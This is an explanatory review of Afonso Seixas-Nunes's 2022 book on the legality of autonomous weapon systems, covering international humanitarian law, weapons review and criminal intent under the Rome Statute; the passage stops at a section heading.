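# Afonso Seixas-Nunes's "The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2022)

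## The book, its author and its main claims

*The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems* is a 2022 monograph on the laws of war by Afonso Seixas-Nunes, a Portuguese Jesuit priest and international lawyer. He asks whether a State may lawfully use an autonomous weapon system (AWS), his term for a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and who is responsible if an attack by one violates the laws of war. In his view, existing law applies to an AWS because it is a weapon, not a new kind of agent on the battlefield. He also denies that AWS create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes a wrong and nobody can properly answer for it. He argues that the gap disappears once the possible causes of a violation are separated, because people are responsible for their own faults and the State that deployed the weapon is responsible for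 what the software did by itself.

### The law he relies on

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, which States adopted in 1977 to supplement them. Seixas-Nunes does not think it matters much that these treaties are older than autonomous weapons. He relies on the International Court of Justice, which wrote in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the principles of humanitarian law apply to all weapons, including future ones. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States*, an April 2022 article, he adds the legal scholar Rain Liivoja's point that the rules are about how people behave, whatever equipment they use (Seixas Nunes, 2022).

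Governments agree that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, including AWS. This is one of eleven guiding principles for AWS that a group of government experts, meeting under a treaty on conventional weapons, adopted in 2019. The dispute is over whether an AWS can comply with IHL and what follows when one does not.

An unlawful strike can lead to two kinds of legal responsibility. Under State responsibility, a State must make reparation for breaches of international law attributable to it. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian-affairs journal, notes that this also applies when the wrongful act involves artificial intelligence. Criminal responsibility falls on individuals. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only natural persons, and its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. Lawyers call the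 state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*. State responsibility has no general *mens rea* requirement, so a State can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no one involved committed a crime. A good part of the book depends on this point.

### Why learning weapons are hard to predict

Programmers write the rules for older automatic weapons. For example, a gun fires if a radar return has a certain speed and heading, and anyone with access to the code can check why it fired. A neural network has no such written rules to inspect. It consists of layers of simple computing units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network's outputs are mostly right. The result is a statistical match between patterns in the data and labels such as "tank".

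As a result, according to Seixas Nunes, nobody can foresee how the layers will process a new input. He says it is also hard to reconstruct why the network gave a particular answer, because people can see the inputs and outputs but not the relations the network found between them. Engineers call such a system a black box. He also cites a 2022 paper by the mathematicians Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen, who reported that current deep-learning techniques typically produce unstable methods, in which a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

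In a post for his publisher's blog, *What happened to the Lubanga Case?* (July 2022), Seixas-Nunes goes further and calls neural networks unpredictable "by definition". That seems too strong. A trained network whose connections no longer change will ordinarily give the same answer to the same input, and testers can measure how often it goes wrong on inputs like those it will meet. They cannot rule out a bad answer to an input unlike any they tried, and such inputs are common on a battlefield. If the system keeps learning during its mission, as he expects some to, earlier test results become even less reliable. The worry is therefore real, but how serious it is depends on the weapon's design and where it is used.

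It is not entirely clear whether Seixas-Nunes thinks autonomous weapon systems (AWS) already exist. The April article calls them "now a reality" and points to Turkish Kargu drones in Syria, Israeli drone swarms in Gaza and Russian Kub-Bla drones in Ukraine, but the July post says they do not yet exist. Whether they exist depends largely on the definition. Amoroso's definition in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law* (2025) does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes weapons already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for hours looking for radio emissions to strike. Seixas-Nunes requires the system to be adaptive, which may exclude weapons like the Harpy NG.

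### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can know and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns to be fairly blamed for what it does, and that the machine cannot take the blame either. He was writing about learning machines in general. Lawyers and ethicists later applied his argument to weapons, where the wrong may be the killing of a civilian and the usual response is a war-crimes trial.

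How far Seixas-Nunes disagrees with Matthias depends on who may fill the gap. For violations that the software causes by itself, Seixas-Nunes concedes in the introduction that it will be impossible to identify any human operative to hold accountable, which is very close to Matthias's position. But he adds that the law already makes the State answer for them. He therefore has an answer if the aim is for somebody to take responsibility for the breach and pay for it, but anyone who thinks justice requires a guilty person will find the gap as wide as before.

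A second qualification comes from the abstract of *The Legitimacy and Accountability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Seixas-Nunes, 2019), the doctoral thesis behind the book. It says that nobody can argue that IHL lacks the tools to deal with these systems, but also that international criminal law will have to accept *dolus eventualis*, the state of mind of a person who foresees that a crime may result, accepts that possibility and acts anyway. Closing the gap in those cases takes a change in criminal law, or at least in how courts read it, so it would be too strong to say that he thinks existing law is enough.

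When Seixas-Nunes says there is no gap, he means that rules are available, and he does not predict whether anyone will use them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Procedural Accountability Gap*, Seixas-Nunes (2021) warned of an "accountability trap" in which States tend to fall silent about their obligations on weaponry, so violations by AWS may go unanswered.

### From thesis to book

Seixas-Nunes was born in Porto in 1973 and earned a law degree before joining the Jesuits in 1998. According to his profile at Boston College Law School, he then studied philosophy and theology, became a priest in 2010, and took a master's degree at the London School of Economics. He completed the thesis at the University of Essex in early 2019. By then he held a research fellowship at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, which is why the book's title page gives Oxford as his affiliation.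 He moved to Saint Louis University School of Law in summer 2021 and is now an associate professor at Boston College.

The book keeps the main argument of the thesis, and the phrase "this thesis" still appears in the introduction. Seixas-Nunes did update the text, and in the introduction he refers to the experts' meeting of September 2020 and to the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He thanks his two supervisors, Noam Lubell and Wayne Martin, in the acknowledgements, along with several specialists in the law of armed conflict and a British major general.

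Cambridge University Press released the electronic edition on 5 May 2022 and the 288-page hardback two weeks later. In July 2026 the law bookseller Wildy was listing a paperback at £29.99, due that October.

### The five chapters

Seixas-Nunes explains the technology first, then governments' and scholars' views of it, and then the treaties and case law. In the blog post, he writes that lawyers cannot confine themselves to legal considerations without understanding what is coming, and that they need to distinguish what is possible today from what is still hypothetical. His technical material is necessarily second-hand. In the April 2022 article, his account of neural networks relies on sources including Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, the paper by Colbrook and colleagues, and explainer pages from the website Unite.AI.

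The first chapter, *Introducing Autonomous Systems of War*, covers how an AWS would work. "Dissociation of risk" means that soldiers are no longer where the danger is, as is already the case with remotely piloted drones. "Dissociation of communication" is newer and means that the operators also stop taking part in the weapon's decisions. Seixas-Nunes divides the software for a mission into three algorithms: one assesses the situation, one makes the selection, and one manages the situation during the attack. Cambridge's summary of the chapter describes machine-learning algorithms as "not deterministic but predictable", which makes little sense because the next sentence describes AWS as unpredictable. He probably meant "predictive", the word used in the April article.

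Chapter two, *AWS*, covers the political and scholarly debate. Seixas-Nunes compares the definitions offered by Ireland, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, reviews the arguments for and against banning AWS before anyone fields them, and proposes his own definition. By his count in April 2022, 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations had called for such a ban. He thinks much of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary, and in the *Final Conclusion* he describes his first aim as putting a "virtual forest of terms" in order.

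The third chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and 'Autonomy'*, discusses the most troublesome of those terms. In philosophy and law, an autonomous being governs itself, whereas engineers mean only that a machine can carry out a task without supervision. Seixas-Nunes calls the shift from one meaning to the other a "misappropriation of language", and the April article has a good example. Additional Protocol I requires those conducting military operations to take constant care to spare civilians. The legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen wrote that operators must ensure that the autonomous system "can exercise constant care". Seixas-Nunes objects that this assigns a human duty to a device. A State must make sure that its weapons comply with the law, but that does not give the weapons duties of their own.

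Seixas-Nunes then argues that the theory of delegation cannot apply to AWS. This theory follows an old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, which holds that whoever acts through another acts himself. If an AWS were a legal agent of the commander, its acts would count as the commander's, and there would be no responsibility gap. Without this theory, he needs another way to connect the harm to a responsible party, which he has to provide in the fifth chapter.

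The fourth chapter, *AWS and the IHL Requirements*, deals with lawfulness. It separates the rules on whether a State may have a weapon at all from the rules on how it may use one in an attack. Seixas-Nunes places the burden of proof on roboticists, who must show that an AWS will reliably comply with IHL. This is a demanding standard, given that he says in the first chapter that AWS cannot be called reliable.

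The fifth chapter, *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is the longest, at 74 pages. Seixas-Nunes first argues that what matters in law is who, or what, complies better with IHL, so a machine is not objectionable merely because it is a machine. He then classifies violations by cause. The last part is about evidence, since a court will have trouble establishing why a black-box system acted as it did. He proposes that the software include "factual algorithms", functions that report which facts the system took into account in selecting its action.

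### Malfunction, accident and error

The book uses "malfunction", "accident" and "error" in narrow senses. A malfunction is a violation caused by technical or hardware failure, as can happen with any weapon. An accident is a violation that investigators can trace to human fault in design, programming, maintenance or command. An error is a violation caused by the system's own processing without human fault, for instance when the software misinterprets incoming data and departs from its mission.

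Suppose an AWS hits an ambulance (the example is not from the book). The strike is a malfunction if a steering fin jammed despite proper servicing. It is an accident if a programmer carelessly loaded the wrong target profile, although a criminal court would not call it one. It is an error if everybody took proper care and the network still classified the ambulance as a rocket launcher. The category does not depend only on which component failed, since the strike is also an accident if the fin jammed because a mechanic skipped an inspection.

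Seixas-Nunes holds the people at fault individually accountable for accidents, whether they are designers, programmers, technicians or commanders, and the deploying State accountable for errors. He gives malfunctions the least attention. In the introduction he rules out individual accountability for them because nobody was at fault, and remarks that scholars have already dealt with the issue for other weapons. He does not say there who, if anyone, is accountable for them.

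The line between accident and error is harder to draw than the definitions suggest. According to the introduction, an error has "no link whatsoever with human behaviour". Yet in the April article Seixas Nunes insists that people determine the design and structure of the algorithm, and he accepts the legal scholar Tim McFarland's view that the behaviour of autonomous software ultimately depends on people, notably its designer and operator. People chose the training data, decided that the testing was sufficient and sent the weapon out. If both statements are about causes, they are hard to reconcile.

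They fit together if they are about fault. People caused the error, in the sense that they built and launched the weapon, but they did nothing blameworthy. On that reading, the category of error shrinks as the law requires more care from those who design, test and deploy the weapon, because conduct that was once careful enough becomes a fault, and the error becomes an accident. Seixas-Nunes does want the law to require more of these people, and says that designers, programmers, technicians and commanders should take on a higher level of responsibility. How much higher determines which violations lead to a person being prosecuted and which lead to a State paying reparation.

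### Reception

A general web search found no review of the book, but it did not include searches of individual journals. Cambridge's online platform counted three citing works in May 2025 and eight in April 2026. These counts do not show how those works use the book.

Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, lists Seixas-Nunes's book in a footnote with nine other recent monographs, as evidence of how large and unmanageable the debate has become. Sari (2026) cites page 82 of the book as one of nine sources for the statement that most definitions of autonomous weapon systems are based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. That citation is in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a University of Exeter working paper that appeared too late for the April count. In these footnotes, neither scholar discusses the book's distinction between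 malfunctions, accidents and errors.

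## Whether an autonomous weapon can be lawful

Suppose a State wants to field a drone that searches a valley for mobile rocket launchers and destroys any it finds, without anyone approving each strike. (The example is not from the book.) IHL has rules about weapons and rules about the people who fight with them, so the State's lawyers must classify the drone before they can tell which rules apply to it.

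### What counts as an AWS

Seixas Nunes defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) by more than its ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. In the April 2022 article, he stresses that an AWS is a weapon system, not a new agent, and that human beings program it for a specific operation. It must also be adaptive, meaning that it can gather new information after a person has activated it and still pursue its original mission.

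Seixas-Nunes overstates the human contribution when he writes that military personnel will establish the program's weights, the strengths of a neural network's connections. People choose the examples and the goal, and training then sets the weights.

Seixas-Nunes also changes the wording of the definition, from "without human intervention" in the April article to "without human supervision" in his July 2022 blog post. A crew that watches the drone on a screen, ready to abort an attack, supervises it without intervening, so the drone is an AWS under the April wording but not under the July one. In the April article he also infers from the 2019 guiding principles that people will remain "in or on the loop" throughout. A person in the loop approves each attack, and a person on the loop watches and can stop it. A weapon that needs approval for each attack is not an AWS under either wording.

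The best-known rival definition, in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012, covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator after somebody has switched it on. Seixas Nunes thinks this definition creates more problems than it solves, but he leaves the full analysis to the book. Unlike his definition, the Pentagon's does not require the weapon to be adaptive, so it includes weapons that follow simple fixed rules.

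The British Ministry of Defence used a much more demanding definition. It wrote in 2017 that an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and Seixas-Nunes notes in the introduction that in 2011 it had regarded such systems as "self-aware". He objects to language that suggests a machine has a will of its own. No weapon of the time came close to meeting the British definition, so Britain could deny having autonomous weapons while developing systems that the Pentagon would have called autonomous.

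### Why he denies that an AWS is an agent

Seixas-Nunes defines an AWS as a weapon system, a classification that other scholars dispute. His argument for it starts from "functional autonomy", his term for autonomy in the engineers' sense. He quotes McFarland, for whom an autonomous system is one that can achieve goals its operator gave it earlier, without continuing instructions from outside. Many computer firewalls fit this description, and nobody thinks a firewall is an agent. Harder tasks need more elaborate software, which may have to detect changes in its surroundings or recognise that a goal is out of reach, but a person still sets the goal. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) similarly compares the autonomy of weapons to human rationality, which is always bounded.

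Seixas-Nunes derives the three mission algorithms from the steps of a military mission, in which soldiers gather and evaluate data, plan, and attack. In the valley, the algorithm for situation assessment would turn camera and radar data into a map of objects, some labelled as launchers. The selection algorithm would choose which launcher to strike, and when and how. The algorithm for situation management would run the attack itself, following a launcher that moves and reacting if a bus drives up beside it.

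Seixas-Nunes also adapts the "OODA loop" of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. His version, the "OOSA loop", replaces "decide" with "select", presumably because deciding suggests an agent. He is not consistent about this, since he writes elsewhere in the introduction of machines that take "lethal targeting decisions".

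All this makes a good case that the drone has no goals of its own. But it doesn't show that the drone is not an agent, because a conscript also carries out a mission that somebody else chose and goes through the same stages. The legal argument is stronger. Additional Protocol I defines combatants as members of the armed forces, who have a right to fight, become prisoners of war on capture, and can stand trial for their crimes, none of which makes sense for a drone.

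Seixas-Nunes cites scholars who disagree, including Hin-Yan Liu and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Liu and Heyns argue that AWS blur the distinction between combatants and weapons, and some writers expect "new agents" on the battlefield. Hughes, Sweeney and Fijalkowski (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, reason that AWS act as both weapons and fighters because they select and engage targets, whereas the existing rules are for humans to apply.

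The two sides are partly talking about different things. Seixas-Nunes is right about the drone's legal status, and therefore about who has the legal duties, but the drone also does some of a soldier's work, as his critics say. Many of the rules on attacks depend on the judgement a soldier would have made just before firing, and classifying the drone as a weapon does not settle how to replace that judgement.

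### Whether a State may have the weapon

In *AWS and the IHL Requirements*, Seixas-Nunes calls the rules on the weapon itself *a priori* requirements and the rules on its use *a posteriori* ones. The *a priori* rules are in Articles 35 and 36 of Additional Protocol I.

Article 35 begins with the principle that the right to choose means of warfare is limited. It prohibits weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and methods that will foreseeably cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. These prohibitions mostly concern what a weapon does on impact, and a missile causes no worse wounds when software chooses its target.

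The ban on indiscriminate weapons is a more serious obstacle. Lawyers base it on Article 51, which prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Software can make a weapon fail this test. If the drone confused launchers with buses so often that it could not be effectively aimed at launchers, no State could lawfully use it in an inhabited valley. Occasional mistakes would not make it indiscriminate, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing.

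Article 36 imposes a duty of legal review. A State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the State, would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The words "some or all" allow a reviewer to approve the drone for an empty desert and reject it for a town. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

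The book places the burden of proof on roboticists, and Seixas-Nunes expects them to find it a "considerable challenge", although Article 36 formally binds States, not engineers. In the April article, however, he quotes the International Court of Justice's ruling in *Nicaragua v. United States* that only rules a State has accepted can limit its armaments. On that basis, a State may have any weapon that no rule forbids, and the burden would seem to fall on those who object. The duty to "determine" in Article 36 best reconciles these two positions. A State without good evidence of how its drone behaves has not determined anything, so it has not complied with the article, even if the drone would have behaved well.

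### Whether a commander may use it

A weapon that passes legal review can still be used illegally, as a rifle can. Three sets of rules apply to each attack.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may target only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A machine can recognise a launcher far more easily than it can tell a farmer with a rifle from a fighter, or detect that a soldier is trying to surrender and is therefore immune from attack. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are, so somebody has to decide what level of confidence the software must reach before it fires.

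Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target will also harm civilians. The attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A computer can estimate how many people are near a launcher, but the value of destroying it depends on the rest of the campaign, for instance on whether the enemy has 50 more or is about to agree to a ceasefire. Lives and military advantage also have no common unit of comparison, and the treaty does not define "excessive".

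In the April article, Seixas Nunes discusses a related objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. A learning system needs examples with precise labels, but the law is deliberately vague, so there may be no correct labels for "proportionate" and "disproportionate" attacks. Seixas Nunes says scholars have hardly explored how to write the laws of war into neural networks.

The precautions in Article 57 govern how people prepare and carry out an attack. Those who plan or decide upon it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and give an effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is the hardest to meet with an AWS. If the commander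 launches a drone at noon and it finds a missile launcher at four, there may be nobody watching when a civilian bus arrives. Either the software has to detect the change, or the commander has to keep the mission so short and the area so small that the judgement made at noon still holds.

*AWS and the IHL Requirements* covers facial recognition and collateral damage estimation, the procedures armed forces use to predict the civilian harm from a strike. Seixas-Nunes concludes that these tools may make compliance easier but do not ensure it in all circumstances. He is surely right, since facial recognition can identify a commander on a target list but cannot determine whether that commander is now wounded and out of the fight. Damage estimation gives a figure for civilian harm but does not weigh it against the expected military advantage, as the proportionality test requires.

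### Reviewing a weapon that adapts

Traditional legal reviews paid little attention to targeting rules, because compliance depended on the person who fired. That approach makes less sense when software picks the target. Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons reviews, therefore includes the targeting rules in the review. If a drone is to verify targets, for example, reviewers must check whether it does so well enough to satisfy Article 57. The text of Article 36 supports including these rules, since it refers to every rule that binds the State. Including them also partly answers the objection that AWS do a soldier's work, because reviewers must examine how well they do it.

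If the drone makes no unlawful strike in 300 independent test attacks, such a review can establish with 95% confidence that its true rate of unlawful strikes is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Both figures hold only for conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones. The book's chapter summaries give no acceptable error rate, so it is hard to know when roboticists would have met their burden. Seixas-Nunes holds that what matters is who or what complies better with IHL, so the natural standard would be the error rate of human soldiers doing the same job, but armed forces seldom have that figure.

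Adaptation makes this harder, but how much depends on what changes. In the weaker form of adaptation, the drone takes in new data but its program stays the same. It may follow a launcher down an unexpected road, but it is still the system that the reviewers tested. If the drone keeps learning during the mission, its connections change, so the system that attacks is no longer exactly the one that passed the review.

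Reviewers can therefore assess a weapon that adapts in the weaker sense, within the conditions they have tested. They cannot approve unrestricted learning in advance, because they do not know what they would be approving. The simplest solution is to switch learning off before launch and treat each later update as a change that may need a new review. The State would lose some of the flexibility that makes learning weapons attractive, but the weapon might still be useful.

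### The case for a ban

Campaigners for a pre-emptive ban would prefer not to leave the question of lawfulness to case-by-case review. They argue that learning machines are inherently unpredictable and therefore unlawful. They also make a moral argument. In December 2021 Peter Maurer, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". Campaigners also fear a responsibility gap. As early as 2013, Heyns called on States to declare national moratoria until they had agreed on rules.

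Seixas-Nunes accepts that AWS are unpredictable, but he does not conclude that they are unlawful as a class. He thinks existing law can deal with them. He also sees large benefits, writing in the introduction that AWS promise to be "safer, faster, and more efficient than human personnel".

This mostly answers the argument from unpredictability. Unpredictable behaviour is far more dangerous in a city than in open sea with only warships present, so existing law supports restrictions on where and against what a State may use an AWS, but not a total ban. But the campaigners are asking for new law. States agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, without first having to prove that every possible use was already illegal. Better compliance with IHL also does not answer the objection that it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill.

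The ICRC's middle position also poses a problem for Seixas-Nunes. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that States prohibit AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, prohibit those that target people, and restrict the rest. Seixas-Nunes wrote in July 2022 that neural networks are unpredictable "by definition". If they are, the first prohibition would seem to cover every AWS that uses one. He can avoid this conclusion by saying that some networks are predictable enough for some tasks.

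### Policy and practice in December 2026

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, and it is unclear whether it has revised it since. The 2023 version keeps almost the same definition. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve each strike. Most AWS need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The terms remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update and observes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

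Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to use autonomous weapons. At the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

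The UN talks have produced no binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) correctly predicted that both countries would oppose this. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

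Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker overnight. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By his account, a "protocol" became an "instrument" of uncertain legal force, and Russia held out until the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed. Under an earlier draft, the agreement would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". That is close to Seixas-Nunes's view that the law already exists.

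Support for a treaty has nevertheless grown. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* midway through the conference. Its count is not directly comparable with Seixas-Nunes's 2022 count of 30 countries, because those countries wanted a ban, while a binding instrument could permit many AWS under restrictions.

The evidence that AWS have been used in battle is weaker than either side's rhetoric suggests. Seixas Nunes gave conflicting answers in 2022 on whether AWS already existed, and the sources for his April examples are weak evidence. He writes that Turkey began to deploy Kargu drones in Syria in 2019, but according to the headline of the *New Scientist* article he cites, they were only "set to be used" there. For the Russian Kub-Bla, he cites a *Wired* article whose subtitle presents the drone's ability to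 identify targets as a claim by its maker. Bareis and Bächle argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that debates about AWS constantly mix present technology with imagined futures.

By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in some conflict zones but not widely deployed, according to ABC News. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims because the wreckage can be the same whether the drone or its operator chose the target.

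## When a person foresaw the harm and went ahead

Seixas-Nunes calls a violation traceable to human fault an "accident". The word fits a mechanic who forgot an inspection better than it fits a programmer, technician or commander who knew that an AWS might attack civilians and allowed its use anyway, though his category covers both. He particularly wants people who knew of the risk to be held criminally responsible, but the Rome Statute makes that difficult.

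### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Statute sets the default *mens rea* for every crime the ICC can try. "Unless otherwise provided", the court can convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence, such as a death, if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way.

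The important word is "will". Continental lawyers distinguish three degrees of *dolus*, or intent. With direct intent, a person wants the result. With oblique intent, they do not want the result but know it is almost inevitable, like someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo. With *dolus eventualis*, they foresee the result as a possibility, reconcile themselves to it and carry on.

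In its *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) on the charges against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the ICC held that Article 30 covers the first two degrees but not the third. The accused must have been aware that the consequence was a "virtual certainty", meaning that it would follow unless something unexpected prevented it. The judges reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include a mere possibility.

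The negotiating records support this reading. A 1996 draft contained a paragraph on recklessness, the common-law counterpart of *dolus eventualis*, with a note that both ideas needed further thought. Later drafts left out *dolus eventualis*, and the negotiators deleted the paragraph on recklessness at the final conference in Rome. The judges also pointed out that the Statute requires courts to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly.

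### What the court decided in Lubanga

The ICC had earlier taken the opposite view in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader, whose forces recruited children under 15. A Pre-Trial Chamber, which decides whether a case should go to trial, ruled in January 2007 that Article 30 includes *dolus eventualis* (ICC (2007)). The chamber held that judges could infer that a suspect accepted the result if the suspect knew of a substantial risk and went ahead, but that if the risk was low, the suspect must have clearly or expressly accepted the result.

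This ruling did not last. The same chamber refrained from relying on *dolus eventualis* in another case in September 2008, as Badar (2009) notes in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*. The Bemba decision followed in 2009, and the Trial Chamber that convicted Lubanga rejected the concept in paragraph 1011 of the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012). It found that the words "will occur" exclude *dolus eventualis* and that the drafters had apparently left it out deliberately.

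Lubanga appealed, arguing among other things that the Trial Chamber had reintroduced *dolus eventualis* by referring to a "sufficient risk" that his plan would lead to a crime. In 2014 the ICC Appeals Chamber agreed that the references to risk were confusing, but found that the Trial Chamber had applied the right test. The Appeals Chamber defined that test as virtual certainty, the same standard as in Bemba.

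Seixas-Nunes does not report this history reliably. In the April 2022 article, he first says that the Trial and Appeals Chambers embraced the Pre-Trial Chamber's acceptance of *dolus eventualis*, and then says that the same two chambers embraced the Bemba judges' rejection of it. Only the second statement is true. The first may be an editing slip, since the two sentences are almost identical and cite the same paragraphs of the appeal judgment. The article's conclusion also depends on the second statement, because there would be little need to amend the Statute if the court had already accepted *dolus eventualis*.

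The July 2022 blog post is more misleading. In it, Seixas-Nunes writes that Lubanga "opened the door" to greater responsibility for programmers by accepting *dolus eventualis*. He does not mention that the court went on to reject *dolus eventualis* in the same case, more than seven years before his post.

### A programmer who knows about the ambulances

In an invented example, tests show that a drone built to hunt military vehicles mistakes one ambulance in 50 for a military vehicle. The programmer has the test report but approves the software without mentioning the problem. The army launches the drone, and it destroys an ambulance. The table shows how the programmer's guilt would depend on their state of mind, assuming a prosecutor can prove everything else.

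| The programmer's state of mind | Rome Statute today | With *dolus eventualis* added |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: wants the drone to destroy ambulances | Guilty | Guilty |
| Near-certainty: does not want this, but knows it is almost inevitable | Guilty | Guilty |
| Accepted risk: thinks it may happen, and accepts that in order to meet a deadline | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Carelessness: never read the report or thought about ambulances | Not guilty | Not guilty |

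Whether the same defect makes harm nearly certain or only a risk depends partly on how much the army uses the drone. If it meets ten ambulances on a short mission, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it will mistake at least one for a military vehicle is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If it meets 200 over a long campaign, the chance is about 98%.

It is unclear whether a court would add up the chances like this. The Lubanga judgment gives some support. Lubanga's plan was to build an army, which is not a crime in itself, and the judges asked whether carrying it out was virtually certain to lead to the recruitment of children under 15. But the same reasoning may also convict any general who starts a long war knowing that some shells will kill civilians by mistake, and few people would say that this knowledge alone makes the general a war criminal. A court would probably want the programmer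 to have foreseen something more specific, such as that the drone would patrol the road to a field hospital.

In the April article, Seixas-Nunes says that designers and programmers should be accountable for unlawful outcomes caused by "lack of due care" in assessing risks. That describes negligence, and a negligent person may never have thought of the danger. *Dolus eventualis* requires that they did, so his amendment would miss some of the people he wants to hold accountable. In the publisher's summary of the book's fifth chapter, his position is more careful, and he wants *dolus eventualis* for "some specific situations of individual accountability".

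### Why he wants a lower threshold

A soldier with a rifle makes the last judgement before firing. With an autonomous weapon system (AWS), people determine much more of the weapon's behaviour before launch, and the person who launches it may have had little to do with that work. Seixas Nunes takes this point from McFarland and applies it to rules of engagement, the orders that say when and within what limits armed forces may use force. He expects programmers to encode these rules in the software. If they encode them badly, the AWS may violate international humanitarian law even though its commander gave a lawful order.

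He compares this with two civilian scandals, over the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme for recovering welfare payments. In both, badly designed software produced false results, with terrible consequences for people wrongly accused of owing money. The comparison is stronger than he shows, because much of the public anger was at managers and officials who kept relying on the software after others had warned them. They are closer to a programmer who accepts a risk than to one who makes an innocent mistake.

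His second argument is that commanders cannot be the only people who answer for the risks, because it is unrealistic to expect them to understand neural networks as specialists do. He still rejects any "dilution" of their responsibility. But a commander who relies on a programmer's assurance may honestly not know about the ambulances. If the law then also excuses the programmer, who did know, no individual is guilty.

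Seixas-Nunes concludes, with some merit, that excluding *dolus eventualis* would eventually mean "a decriminalisation of IHL". A soldier who sees a red cross through the gunsight and fires knows what the target is, whereas a programmer working months earlier knows only an error rate. The programmer may be just as indifferent to the deaths but has foreseen only a probability, and Article 30 requires near-certainty. AWS would therefore put some killings beyond the ICC's reach, because people who can foresee only risks would make the decisive choices.

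"Decriminalisation" is still too strong a word. IHL would prohibit the attack whatever the programmer was thinking, and a programmer who wanted it could still be guilty. National courts can also apply their own criminal law, which in some countries includes *dolus eventualis*. The problem also predates AWS, since an artillery officer may shell a house thinking that civilians may be inside, without being virtually certain of harming them.

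### Whether it takes a treaty amendment

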